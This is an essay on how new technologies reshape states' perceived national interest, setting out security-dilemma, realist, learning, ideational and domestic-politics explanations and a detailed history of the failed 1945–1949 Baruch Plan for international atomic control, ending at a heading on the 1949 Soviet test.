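# How new technologies change what states see as their national interest: nuclear weapons, space and artificial intelligence

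## How states decide that a technology affects their national interest

The national interest is what a country needs, or should want, in its dealings with other countries. Governments cite it to justify alliances, wars, tariffs and treaties. Scholars of international relations disagree about whether it exists apart from what a government believes, and new technology makes that disagreement matter in practice. An atomic bomb, a satellite or a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system can give leaders something new to fear, offer them an advantage, or show them that a rival is further along than they thought.

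Two governments can reach opposite conclusions about the same technology, and a government can change its view even when the technology has not changed. Scholars have proposed four main explanations for such changes. Leaders may be responding to shifts in power and threat, learning from experience, adopting ideas that circulate among states or within their own, or responding to pressure from domestic groups. Because these explanations overlap, the main task is to find evidence that fits one and not the others.

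### Interests, threats and shocks

According to Scott Burchill's *The National Interest in International Relations Theory*, the term "national interest" came into common use during the debates over the framing of the US Constitution at the end of the eighteenth century. Burchill relies on the historian Charles Beard, who studied American diplomatic records and suspected that politicians had often presented the economic interests of certain groups as those of the whole nation.

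Constructivists hold that shared ideas, as well as weapons and wealth, shape what states want, but they have tried to keep an objective core in the idea of national interest. Alexander Wendt, the best known of them, distinguishes a state's objective interests, which are what the state and its society need to survive and carry on, from its subjective interests, which are what its leaders actually prefer. E-International Relations' *The Thrust of Wendtian Constructivism* sets out his claim that a state will not last if its leaders persistently misjudge its objective needs. Wendt borrows a short list of those needs, "life, liberty and property", and adds collective self-esteem. The addition matters for technology because a rival's invention can damage a country's standing without threatening its territory.

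The concept of an objective national interest is weak because nobody can observe such an interest, least of all in a weapon or machine that nobody has yet used. Historians can observe beliefs, so a more workable term is perceived national interest, which means what a country's leaders, and the groups that influence them, believe the country needs or should want.

Strictly speaking, states do not have beliefs. Wendt observes in *The state as person in international theory* that scholars of nearly every school still attribute rationality, interests and beliefs to them, properties that people associate first with human beings. This shorthand is harmless until officials within a government disagree. After a foreign test, air force officials may be convinced that a technology affects the national interest while finance ministry officials are not, and referring to "the state's view" then hides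 the disagreement that needs explaining.

Threat perception is a judgement of how likely and how bad a harm is, and of who or what would cause it. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) gave two reasons why governments that agree on the facts can still judge a threat differently. Leaders differ in how much they will give up for a little more safety, and in how hostile they expect the other side to be. After the First World War, French leaders saw more danger in Germany than British leaders did, and they gave up more to guard against it, keeping a larger army and moving quickly against German assertiveness. Americans made similar judgements when they debated whether to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Its advocates thought catastrophe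 would be "all but certain" if the Soviets got the bomb first.

A technological shock is a sudden event that shows leaders that a technology can do more than they had assumed, or that others have it sooner than they had assumed. Because governments start from different assumptions, the same launch or test can shock one and leave another indifferent. Observers can also disagree about how large a shock is. Joseph Nye (2011) writes in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* that identifying "revolutions in military affairs" is arbitrary, but that some turning points, such as gunpowder and the industrial revolution, are plainly larger than others.

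A shock can also be hard to interpret. In the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, new missiles destroyed tanks and aircraft that cost many times as much, and early analysts concluded that the defender had regained the advantage. A few years later, Jervis reported that closer study had cast doubt on this conclusion, and he declined to judge whether it was right.

After a shock, a government may change what it wants or only how it goes about getting it. Under the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands. Both governments still wanted security for their possessions, but they had found a cheaper way to get it. Germany changed much more after the Second World War. *Revolutionary Thinking* (Rosato 2006), a review of work on foreign policy change, treats the German case as a prominent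 example of a collapsed idea: the belief that security could come only from armed expansion did not survive the defeat.

Charles Hermann's *Changing Course* (1990) distinguishes four levels of policy change. A government may put more or less effort into an existing policy, adopt new instruments, adopt new goals, or change its whole orientation towards the world. The important distinction is between new instruments and new goals. Budgets are a poor guide to it, because a government can triple its spending on an aim it has held for a century.

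### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make a rival feel less safe, so both end up worse off. This can happen even if neither state is an aggressor, as long as no higher authority can enforce their promises and each government has to guess what the other intends.

Jervis cites a British army memorandum of March 1903 about a railway. Britain ruled India, Russia was expanding through Central Asia, and W. G. Nicholson was considering whether Britain should extend a line from Quetta to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He reasoned that if only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, it would gain a considerable offensive advantage. If both built, the two lines would offset each other, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to end up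 neither better nor worse off. He concluded that, on balance, building was to Britain's advantage.

A Russian officer could have made the same argument with the countries reversed. Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned a fourth possibility, in which neither side builds a railway and both keep their money and their existing security. Nicholson also called the British line's advantage defensive and the Russian line's offensive, though either line could carry troops in both directions.

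Leaders who do not see the security dilemma tend to make it worse, because they treat a rival's alarm as an admission of guilt. When a Senate committee examined the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember a Biblical warning: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". Leaders who reasoned this way would be unable to tell a frightened Soviet Union from an aggressive one.

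Jervis found two conditions that ease the dilemma. One is that defence costs less than attack. Suppose Russia spends 100 on forces that could attack, and Britain can offset each unit of that with 0.6 units of its own. Britain spends 60. This makes Russia a little less secure, so it spends another 36 to restore its position, and Britain then spends about another 22. The increases shrink each round, and total spending levels off at roughly 156 for Russia and 94 for Britain. If offsetting a unit costs 1.2 instead, Britain spends 120, Russia responds with another 144 and Britain with another 173, and the increases keep growing. In general, if offsetting a unit costs *k*, combined spending settles at 100/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1, and otherwise grows without limit. The figures are invented, but they illustrate Jervis's argument that when defence has the advantage, each reaction is smaller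 than the increase that provoked it.

The other condition is that observers can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Forts and fixed guns cannot advance into another country. Russia laid its railways to a broader gauge than its neighbours used, which made it harder to supply an army crossing the border in either direction. A government that buys such defences makes itself safer without making other states less safe. Its neighbours can also infer something about its intentions from what it buys, because an aggressor would need different equipment, and buying it would give them warning.

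Jervis combined the two conditions into four "worlds":

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell them apart** | Doubly dangerous: even governments content with what they have must behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma persists, but both sides can be reasonably secure at once. Most periods of history resemble this. |
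| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but conquest remains possible. Peaceful governments can arm differently from aggressive ones and can expect some warning. | Doubly stable. |

It is hard to classify real weapons as offensive or defensive. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat who took part in the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought a weapon was one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at". Anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive because they have to wait for enemy planes, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Jervis accepts that the distinction is difficult to draw but argues that it can still be used, because some equipment is far more useful for one purpose than the other even when there is no clear dividing line.

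Leaders act on what they believe about a technology, even when they are wrong. By 1914 trenches and machine guns had given the defender an overwhelming advantage, but hardly any leaders understood this. Jervis argues that if they had, Europe would have been in the doubly stable world, and each army would have had reason that summer to rush for its own trenches rather than for enemy territory.

Nuclear weapons complicate the distinction between offensive and defensive technology. No government can protect its cities against a large nuclear attack, but a government that expects destruction in return has no reason to attack first, so the effect resembles a world in which defence has the advantage. This condition, in which neither rival can protect itself from devastating harm, whoever attacks first, is called mutual vulnerability. Under it, a system that defends cities counts as offensive, because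 a government whose own people are safe can threaten other countries' people without fearing retaliation.

The security dilemma explains conflict only between governments that would both settle for what they have. If one of them wants more, reassurance is a mistake. British leaders in the 1930s thought Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War. Jervis argues that their policy would have suited a Germany content with the status quo, but that it "helped destroy Europe".

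### Power and threat

Realists, who believe that states always compete for power, have the simplest explanation of why interests change. Hans Morgenthau, whose *Politics Among Nations* (1948) shaped the American study of international politics, held that leaders think and act in terms of interest defined as power. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), attributed states' behavior to the international system rather than to human ambition. He argued that states must look after themselves because no authority stands above them, and that what each can safely do depends on how capabilities are distributed among them.

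When a new technology shifts capabilities, or seems about to, governments that fall behind must build their own version, find an ally who has one, or accept a weaker position. Waltz did not think that a new weapon by itself changed the international system. *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*, John Ruggie's critique of Waltz's book, includes Waltz's list of things that change while the system stays the same, including "technological advances are made; weaponry is radically transformed". Ruggie objects that Waltz explains continuity better than change, because Waltz's definition of structure does not capture even very large historical transformations.

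In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt amended balance-of-power theory by arguing that leaders respond to threat, not just power. How threatening a state seems depends on its power, its distance, its ability to attack and how aggressive its intentions appear. This explains why the United States never feared British warheads as it feared Soviet ones. It also fits Jervis's observation that after Hitler's rise, Britain and France each felt safer when the other rearmed.

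If power and threat drive what states see as their interests, states should react to a technological shock promptly and roughly in proportion to the change in capability. Any government in the same position should react in much the same way, whatever its party or ideology. It should change its methods but still pursue survival and relative position, and its rivals should imitate whatever works.

Evidence against the theory would include different reactions to the same event by two governments in similar positions, alarm over a capability that had not changed, or a long delay before a government reacted. Jeffrey Legro's *Whence American Internationalism* (2000) describes such a delay. Americans abandoned a unilateral approach to European security only after the Second World War. The United States already had the world's largest economy in 1918, so if power determined interests, the change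 should have come after the First.

A realist can reasonably reply that in 1945 a single hostile power was in a position to dominate Europe, while in 1918 none was. But this reply depends on Walt's version of the theory, in which perceived intentions count. Realists who adopt it must also explain how leaders judge those intentions, and capabilities alone cannot explain that.

### Learning

Beliefs about a rival come largely from experience, often other people's. Lebow and Zhang (2024), in *History, Learning, and International Relations*, note that the lessons leaders take from history help determine what they regard as a threat. Those lessons can be badly wrong. Bismarck's wars of German unification surprised European leaders by being quick, fairly cheap and decisive. According to Jervis, the leaders assumed that the next war would be similar. So they recruited allies in advance, since there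 might be no time to find any once fighting started. They also raised military budgets sharply whenever a rival did, and in 1914 they felt strong pressure to strike first. The war became a stalemate. The next generation was so convinced that another war would go the same way that in 1939 the British and French barely considered attacking in the west while German forces were busy in Poland. The Germans had meanwhile spent their money looking for a way around fixed defences.

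So in this literature, learning does not necessarily bring improvement. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis had explained the errors psychologically. He argued that people fit new evidence to what they already believe and generalise too freely from the last dramatic event, particularly one they lived through.

After learning the facts about a new technology, a state still has to work out what follows from them. In 1946 the American writers Bernard Brodie and William Borden had much the same information about the atomic bomb. Brodie concluded that the main purpose of armed forces must now be to prevent wars, while Borden concluded that a nuclear war was likely and that the United States had to prepare to win it.

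The most widely used distinction, between simple and complex learning, comes from Nye (1987), *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*. Simple learning changes the methods used to pursue an aim, but not the aim. Complex learning changes the aim itself, or the beliefs about the world behind it. Nye's notes refer to an earlier pair of terms from the study of organisations, single-loop and double-loop learning, which Chris Argyris often explained with a thermostat. Switching on the heating when a room gets cold is single-loop learning, while double-loop learning would involve questioning whether the thermostat's setting was right. Nye applied his distinction to US–Soviet relations and found that the degree of learning varied between nuclear questions.

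If states learn from shocks, people who lived through an event or had to manage it should change their minds more than those who watched from a distance, and the new belief should appear before the new policy. States could also change their aims while the balance of power stays the same, which a strict realist would not expect.

It is hard to prove that a state changed its policy because its leaders learned something. Jack Levy objected in *Learning and foreign policy* (1994) that scholars often infer learning from the very policy change it is meant to explain, which makes the explanation circular. Leaders also cite history for reasons of their own. Levy's examples include Harry Truman on Korea and Anthony Eden on Suez, who both invoked the "lessons of Munich", the 1938 agreement with Hitler that came to stand for the folly of concessions. Each may have learned from Munich, or may equally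 have cited it to win support for a decision he had already made.

Measuring belief separately from policy avoids this circularity. Jervis cites surveys of American military officers that do so. In the 1950s, officers were divided over whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand. Less than twenty years later, 36 per cent of officers surveyed judged Soviet motives to be primarily defensive. This evidence of a shift in opinion does not depend on how anyone interprets détente, the easing of US–Soviet tension in the 1970s. But different officers answered each survey, so the results cannot show whether individuals changed their minds, which would be learning, or whether younger people with different views replaced them.

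Confusion over the word "learning" has added to the difficulty. Philip Tetlock distinguished five uses of it in studies of foreign policy, some of them incompatible with one another. Bishoy Zaki, in *Policy Learning*, still finds a "minefield" of overlapping concepts in public policy research. The safest course is to treat learning as a change of belief that follows from experience, whether or not the new belief is correct, and to require evidence of it from before the policy, in minutes, private letters or statements against the speaker's own interests. A belief that already appears in a leader's papers from before the shock was not learned from it.

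### Ideas

In *National interests in international society*, Martha Finnemore (1996) asked how states know what they want at all, a more basic question than realists or students of learning had asked. She argued that states acquire many of their wants from the international society around them, which she studied as a structure of "meaning and social value" rather than power. In one of her cases, officials at UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, taught governments from the 1950s that a modern state ought to have an agency to direct scientific research. Governments then created such agencies, including some that had very few scientists.

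On Finnemore's account, a technology becomes part of a state's national interest when other states and international bodies come to expect a proper state to have it, or a decent state to do without it. Evidence for this would be countries with very different needs adopting similar goals at about the same time. If governments instead adopt the goal only when their own industry or security requires it, her explanation adds little to the realist one.

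Legro's theory concerns the ideas that already govern a country's foreign policy and why they rarely change. In *Rethinking the World*, Legro compared the United States and Germany before and after the world wars, Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, and the Soviet Union. He found that big changes happen in two stages and need a particular combination of expectations, events and ready replacement ideas.

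In the first stage, the old idea collapses. As Rosato summarises the argument, this happens only if the government has acted as the idea prescribed and the policy has failed. If a government departs from its traditional policy and things go badly, defenders of the tradition can say that the government should never have strayed, and the old idea becomes stronger. American entry into the First World War can be read this way. The country broke with its habit of staying out of European wars, many Americans were disappointed with the outcome, and it then returned to that habit.

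In the second stage, a new idea becomes established in place of the old one, though many attempts fail at this point. The new idea must already exist, have influential supporters and be borne out by early results. Few influential Americans advocated abandoning unilateralism after the First World War, but many did after the Second. Some were strategists who saw Europe as the pivot of world power, and others were heirs of Woodrow Wilson's internationalism. Their programmes were close enough for the two groups to form a coalition. Without an available replacement, people tend to return to the old idea, however badly it has worked.

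Legro's two stages suit technological shocks well because they explain why so many of them change nothing. A rival's successful test is not in itself a failure of a state's own policy, so someone has to argue that the old policy led to the surprise, and someone has to have another policy ready. Evidence against the theory would include leaders abandoning an idea they had never acted on, or a new idea taking hold without organised support or early success. In *What China Will Want*, Legro (2007) applied the theory to forecasting, arguing that neither China's growing power nor its growing trade determines what its leaders will want, because that also depends on the doctrines they use to justify action.

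Patrick Jackson and Nexon (2001), in *Whence Causal Mechanisms?*, doubt that Legro's two stages are separate. Legro himself nearly concedes that an old idea is unlikely to be meaningfully discredited until people have an alternative to compare it with. If so, the alternative matters in both stages, and separating them gains little. Jackson and Nexon also question his use of presidents' State of the Union messages to gauge what Americans collectively believed. A president gives such a speech to move opinion, they argue, so it is part of the process under study and a poor measure of it. Both criticisms are persuasive, especially the second, because presidents often announce a national consensus when they are trying to create one.

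Research on economic policy has a similar gap. The sociologist John Campbell (2002) reviewed studies of how ideas shape policy and found that they often failed to identify the mechanism. The studies do suggest that an established framework gives way when it has no clear remedy for a serious problem. In the 1970s, Keynesian economics had no clear remedy for persistent inflation combined with slow growth and high unemployment, and it lost its place as the guiding doctrine. Campbell thought scholars needed to give far more attention to who brings new ideas into government and which institutions give those people access.

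### Domestic politics

An epistemic community is a network of experts who carry a shared understanding of a problem into government. Peter Haas gave the term its standard meaning in 1992. Its members hold common beliefs about cause and effect, agree on what counts as good evidence, and want broadly the same policy. They can gain influence when policymakers are uncertain. A minister faced with something unfamiliar and technical asks for advice, the advisers define the problem, and in time some of them take jobs in the agencies that deal with it. Emanuel Adler used the concept to explain the rise of nuclear arms control.

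If a network of experts caused a government to change its view of the national interest, the new view should match what the network was already arguing, down to its vocabulary, and should spread through the offices its members had access to. The explanation fails if the experts were divided on the question, or if leaders decided first and then recruited advisers who agreed with them. Rival governments may also host branches of the same network, which lets ideas pass between them even where official diplomacy may not.

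Politicians can also persuade the public that a technology affects the national interest. Securitization is the process by which an issue comes to be accepted as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan, who developed the idea in the 1990s, treated security as a speech act, in which a person with authority declares that something valued is in mortal danger and that ordinary rules will not save it. The audience may accept or reject the claim. Winston Churchill argued in this way as First Lord of the Admiralty. He said of small countries that were buying large warships, "It is sport to them. It is death to us," because Britain needed such ships to survive and they did not.

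Securitization succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim of a threat. An alarming speech that parliament and voters dismiss is only an attempt. Successful securitization should lead to secrecy, emergency money or powers that people would have resisted the year before. If a government takes exceptional measures quietly, without trying to persuade anyone, securitization doesn't explain them. The theory also doesn't address whether the danger is real. Critics of alarmist politicians sometimes forget that a securitized threat can be genuine.

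Organisations that gain from a threat may also influence how a state sees its interests, as Beard suspected. Jervis observes that cooperation becomes especially hard when pressure from a military-industrial complex makes arms attractive for their own sake. Governments with urgent needs at home, however, find an arms race more expensive and behave as if they were less vulnerable. An organisation can sincerely hold a belief that benefits it. In 1920 the General Board of the US Navy declared that "a nation must advance or retrocede in world position", which its members no doubt believed and which also served the navy's interests.

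Timing is a useful test of whether an agency or firm used a shock as an opportunity. It did so if it wanted a programme before the shock, failed to get it, and afterwards presented the same programme as the necessary response. Showing that an organisation benefited from a policy proves little by itself, because almost any policy enriches somebody. Evidence against this explanation would be a government overriding the organisations with most to gain, or agreeing to limits they oppose.

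### Four questions for every case

The four explanations rarely exclude one another. A shift in power can alarm a state, experts can define what that shift means, and a ministry can gain funding as a result. Asking the same questions about each episode makes it easier to weigh the explanations across cases as different as the atomic bomb and AI.

A shock may reveal a new capability, a familiar capability in new hands, or a weakness at home that leaders had overlooked. Analysts need to distinguish what the event demonstrated from what people thought it demonstrated, because the two can differ greatly and the difference may take years to discover.

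Presidents, officers, scientists and voters do not all change their views at the same time, and some may have held the "new" view all along, so it matters whose view changed. Levy's objection applies fully here, so the best evidence is what people wrote or said in private before the policy changed. Cases where new people took office should be treated separately from cases where those already in office changed their minds.

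One way to tell whether a technological shock changed a state's aims or only its methods is to look for something the government would have refused before the shock and accepted afterwards, or the reverse. The drawbacks of that choice and its chance of success must have stayed the same. Larger budgets and new agencies do not show whether aims or only methods changed. A government that stops seeking superiority over its rival after decades of trying has changed an aim.

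The rival may have matched the new programme, ignored it, or offered limits. If it arms in response, that will look like proof that the original fear was justified, although Nicholson's railway shows how two governments can each give the other such proof. Much then depends on whether the rival's leaders could tell a defensive step from an offensive one, and whether they drew the same lesson from the shock.

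## The American atomic monopoly and the failed plan for international control, 1945–1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, dropped two on Japan in August, and was the only country to have them for the next four years. In June 1946 its government offered to place the technology under an international authority and eventually to get rid of its own bombs. The Soviet Union rejected the terms, continued its own programme and tested a bomb in August 1949. The American offer is harder to explain than the Soviet refusal, because governments seldom propose to give up a decisive weapon that only they have.

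### Appeals before the bomb existed

Scientists argued for international control while the bomb was still secret and unfinished. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, in May 1944 and President Franklin Roosevelt in August. He urged both men to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. In a memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt that July, Bohr warned of an arms race and called for a full exchange of information and some "guarantee of common security" (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). He did not explain how anyone would verify an agreement, or what would happen to the existing plants.

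Bohr persuaded neither Churchill nor Roosevelt. Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Bohr believed he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but their meeting mainly left the president wondering whether Bohr was a security risk.

In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, advised Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that other countries could catch up within four years and that too much secrecy could start an arms race with the Soviet Union. They wanted to share the science, keep the manufacturing details secret and have an international body carry out inspections. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb just under five years later.

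In December 1944 Stimson wanted a real concession from the Soviet Union, such as a more liberal regime, in return for atomic information. By July 1945 he thought the United States should force such a change before cooperating at all. By September he had realised that Moscow would never make such concessions, and he proposed a simple covenant instead. The Soviets would not build a bomb, and the West would share peaceful atomic energy and promise not to use its own bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that a bold proposal was easier for him to make because he was about to retire.

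Bohr, Bush and Conant had already put the main argument on paper a year before Hiroshima, but the bombing made other people willing to listen to it.

### Why radical proposals got a hearing

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that atomic weapons were a means of destruction "hitherto unknown", that no adequate military defence against them existed, and that no nation could keep a monopoly of them. If they were right, the United States would eventually lose its advantage, and a permanent danger would follow.

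Zaidi and Dafoe argue that a spectacular new technology, combined with a sense of crisis in world politics, lets officials consider proposals that would normally look naive. Both conditions held in 1945. People had just lived through a catastrophic war and felt that ordinary politics had failed, and governments were already building new institutions such as the United Nations. About thirty atomic scientists went to Washington that autumn to lobby, and politicians and journalists listened to them. No government was discussing comparable controls on any other weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, describes such periods of openness to radical proposals as brief.

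Others considered more violent options at the same time. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, often a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the American control plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. Like Bohr, these men believed the monopoly would not last, but they disagreed with him about what to do before it ended.

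Public opinion offered little guidance. In surveys in September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, while 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, had expected the bomb to make Soviet diplomats more accommodating in negotiations. Because it did not, he came to favour cooperation. In December 1945 he took a version of a plan by Vannevar Bush to Moscow, where Stalin agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy.

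### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The United States then needed a detailed proposal. Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and the committee recruited five consultants. David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency, chaired the group. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, knew far more about the subject than the others and had to teach them. The other three were business executives. They finished their report on 16 March 1946, after about seven weeks of nearly full-time work.

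Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) started by trying to design a system of inspection, but they concluded that inspection alone would fail. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* explains that making fuel for power stations involves much of the same work as making bombs. It argues that if governments could do that work and only promised not to make weapons, each would suspect the others, and the suspicion would itself be a reason to cheat.

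The practical obstacles to inspection were almost as serious. One type of uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors per plant, who would have to check people as well as instruments and track where scientists worked. Able people would not want such a job. Inspectors would also fall behind the science, and so would not know how to look for a factory that used a principle unfamiliar to them.

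The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. A new Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, would own the world's uranium and the plants that turned it into nuclear explosives. It would also do the research on weapons, so that it knew at least as much as anyone trying to evade its controls. Countries could still run safer activities under licence. The scheme depended on uranium being the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, which meant the authority would not have to watch every mine in the world.

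This would have made inspection much simpler. With only the authority allowed to enrich uranium, any national enrichment plant would have been a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also have spread its plants among several countries. A government that seized those on its territory would have alarmed the others, which would have had plants nearby with which to respond. The plan's design would thus have met Jervis's condition that observers can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, which atomic energy did not naturally meet.

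The consultants thought the authority could "denature" reactor fuel by adding material that made it useless for bombs. They admitted that the method was not foolproof, but other scientists soon criticised them for relying on it, and later experience has not vindicated it.

Moving from an American monopoly to international ownership was a harder problem. Barnard and colleagues expected the American position to change profoundly within five to twenty years anyway, and thought that sharing theoretical knowledge might speed up a rival by a year or so. International control would begin with raw materials. Negotiators would decide when the United States gave up its plants and bombs, and Acheson's committee stressed that the plan set no date for ending bomb production. If the arrangement collapsed halfway, the consultants wrote, the United States would still be "in a favorable position with regard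 to atomic weapons". That assurance helped make the plan acceptable in Washington, but the State Department published the report, so Soviet officials could read it too.

### What Baruch changed

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. He kept the international authority but left more of the mining and refining to private industry.

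Baruch's most conspicuous change was to add penalties. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, the consultants had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto such punishment in the Security Council, so Baruch wanted no veto in atomic matters.

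Baruch was also blunter about the order of concessions. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and share its knowledge of how to make them only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place. One of the authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this sequence as a hidden American veto, because Washington could learn what the Soviet Union had and then withdraw after giving up little. The sequence predated Baruch. The consultants had put raw materials first, and Bush's plan of November 1945 had placed inspections before American disarmament.

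Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the Security Council veto was the wrong issue for Baruch to fight over. They reasoned that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they chose, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council voted. By then Baruch had stressed the veto so much in public that he could hardly drop the issue.

### Gromyko's counterproposal

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a draft treaty that reversed the order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, though only the United States had any to destroy. A committee would then work out how to police the ban.

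| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous activities** | An international authority owns and runs them, including uranium mining | The authority owns or manages them; private firms keep a larger role in mining and refining | Governments keep them but may not make weapons |
| **Punishment** | Left open | Fixed penalties, with no veto | National laws; the veto remains |
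| **American bombs** | Given up at a stage still to be negotiated | Given up once controls are working | Destroyed within three months |

Each government was asking the other to take the first irreversible step. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium deposits and laboratories, which it could not hide again, and the United States would have to destroy its bombs and rely on inspectors who did not yet exist.

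### Two readings of the same plan

Baruch told the commission that the way he proposed was "plain, peaceful, generous, just". Many Americans thought any offer to end their country's monopoly was generous. Other governments were broadly sympathetic. According to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico spoke in support of Baruch's plan on the day Gromyko made his counterproposal, although the British representative warned that the plan would require great mutual confidence.

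Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, understood how the American plan for international control looked from Moscow. The Soviet Union had bargaining power because the United States did not know how far Soviet science had advanced or what uranium and thorium the country had. Wallace complained that the United States was asking the Soviet Union to reveal both at once, and would then decide whether to continue with the plan. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the transition to international control. The physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international authority to be "in reality, probably… American".

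The historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, uses late-1946 cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, from Stalin's files to show how Soviet leaders handled the negotiations. On 29 October Molotov attacked the American plan at the UN as a way to preserve the monopoly, and warned that "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else" might appear on the other side.

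The Soviet position then became more flexible, at least on paper. Skobel'tsyn had written to Molotov on 12 October that the delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On 7 November Molotov asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. The inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Holloway warns against reading the cables as evidence that either man wanted an agreement, or thought one possible. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and a reasonable-sounding alternative helped him deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly.

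On 30 December 1946 the commission approved its report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to the New York newspaper account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the report still ruled out any veto that would protect a wilful violator. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

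### Secrecy, spies and Congress

American enthusiasm had faded well before the vote. In February 1946, while the consultants were still at work, newspapers revealed that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets in Canada and the United States. That month the American diplomat George Kennan sent his "Long Telegram" from Moscow, arguing that Soviet policy was inherently expansionist. Soviet pressure on Iran and Turkey seemed to support his view. By the middle of the year, in Zaidi and Dafoe's account, the Truman administration was negotiating only for propaganda.

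Secrecy had also kept the government from thinking clearly about what it was offering to give up. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. Because he based this partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's best uranium, few people knew enough to challenge him, and classification rules silenced some who did. In January 1946 military planners called for 196 atomic bombs for a war with the Soviet Union, but at the end of that year the country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few there were.

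People who might have improved the plan were busy with domestic politics. Congress was deciding whether the military or civilians should control atomic energy at home, and scientists spent much of 1946 lobbying for civilian control. Republicans tended to favour military control and to be less supportive of international control. The spy scandal strengthened their case on both questions. Groves may have leaked the story, though Zaidi and Dafoe note that the leak could also have come from the FBI or the Justice Department.

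### Could any plan have worked?

Looking back forty years later, Gromyko had no doubt that Stalin would have insisted on having a bomb of his own. Historians give further reasons to doubt that Stalin would have accepted international control, citing his hostility to foreign inspectors and his apparent lack of fear of either the bomb or an arms race. In 1946 Soviet scientists were still struggling to build their first experimental reactor, and their first bomb test was more than two and a half years away when the commission voted. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) therefore overstates Soviet progress when it adds that Stalin was already close to having a bomb.

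The crash programme alone does not settle the matter, because a government can build a weapon while remaining willing to trade it away. The United States also kept making bombs throughout the talks. Gromyko said in the same passage that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Nobody tested what Stalin would have done if he had believed otherwise, because no American proposal had the United States disarm early. The historian Vladislav Zubok speculates that if Stalin had died in late 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

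Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own, so better-informed officials or a more tactful negotiator would probably have changed nothing. Their strongest evidence concerns inspection. American planners did not know where most Soviet atomic facilities were, which was one reason a preventive attack was impractical. Inspectors thorough enough to reassure Washington would have found the facilities. Because American generals were discussing such an attack, Soviet leaders had good reason to treat inspection as reconnaissance.

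This argument is more convincing than one that rests on Stalin's character alone, because the risk it describes would have troubled any Soviet leader. The ten-to-nothing vote mattered so little because the ten governments in favour did not face that risk. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, likewise think Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They contrast it with the 1968 non-proliferation treaty, which the superpowers reached once both were vulnerable.

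### The Soviet test of August 1949

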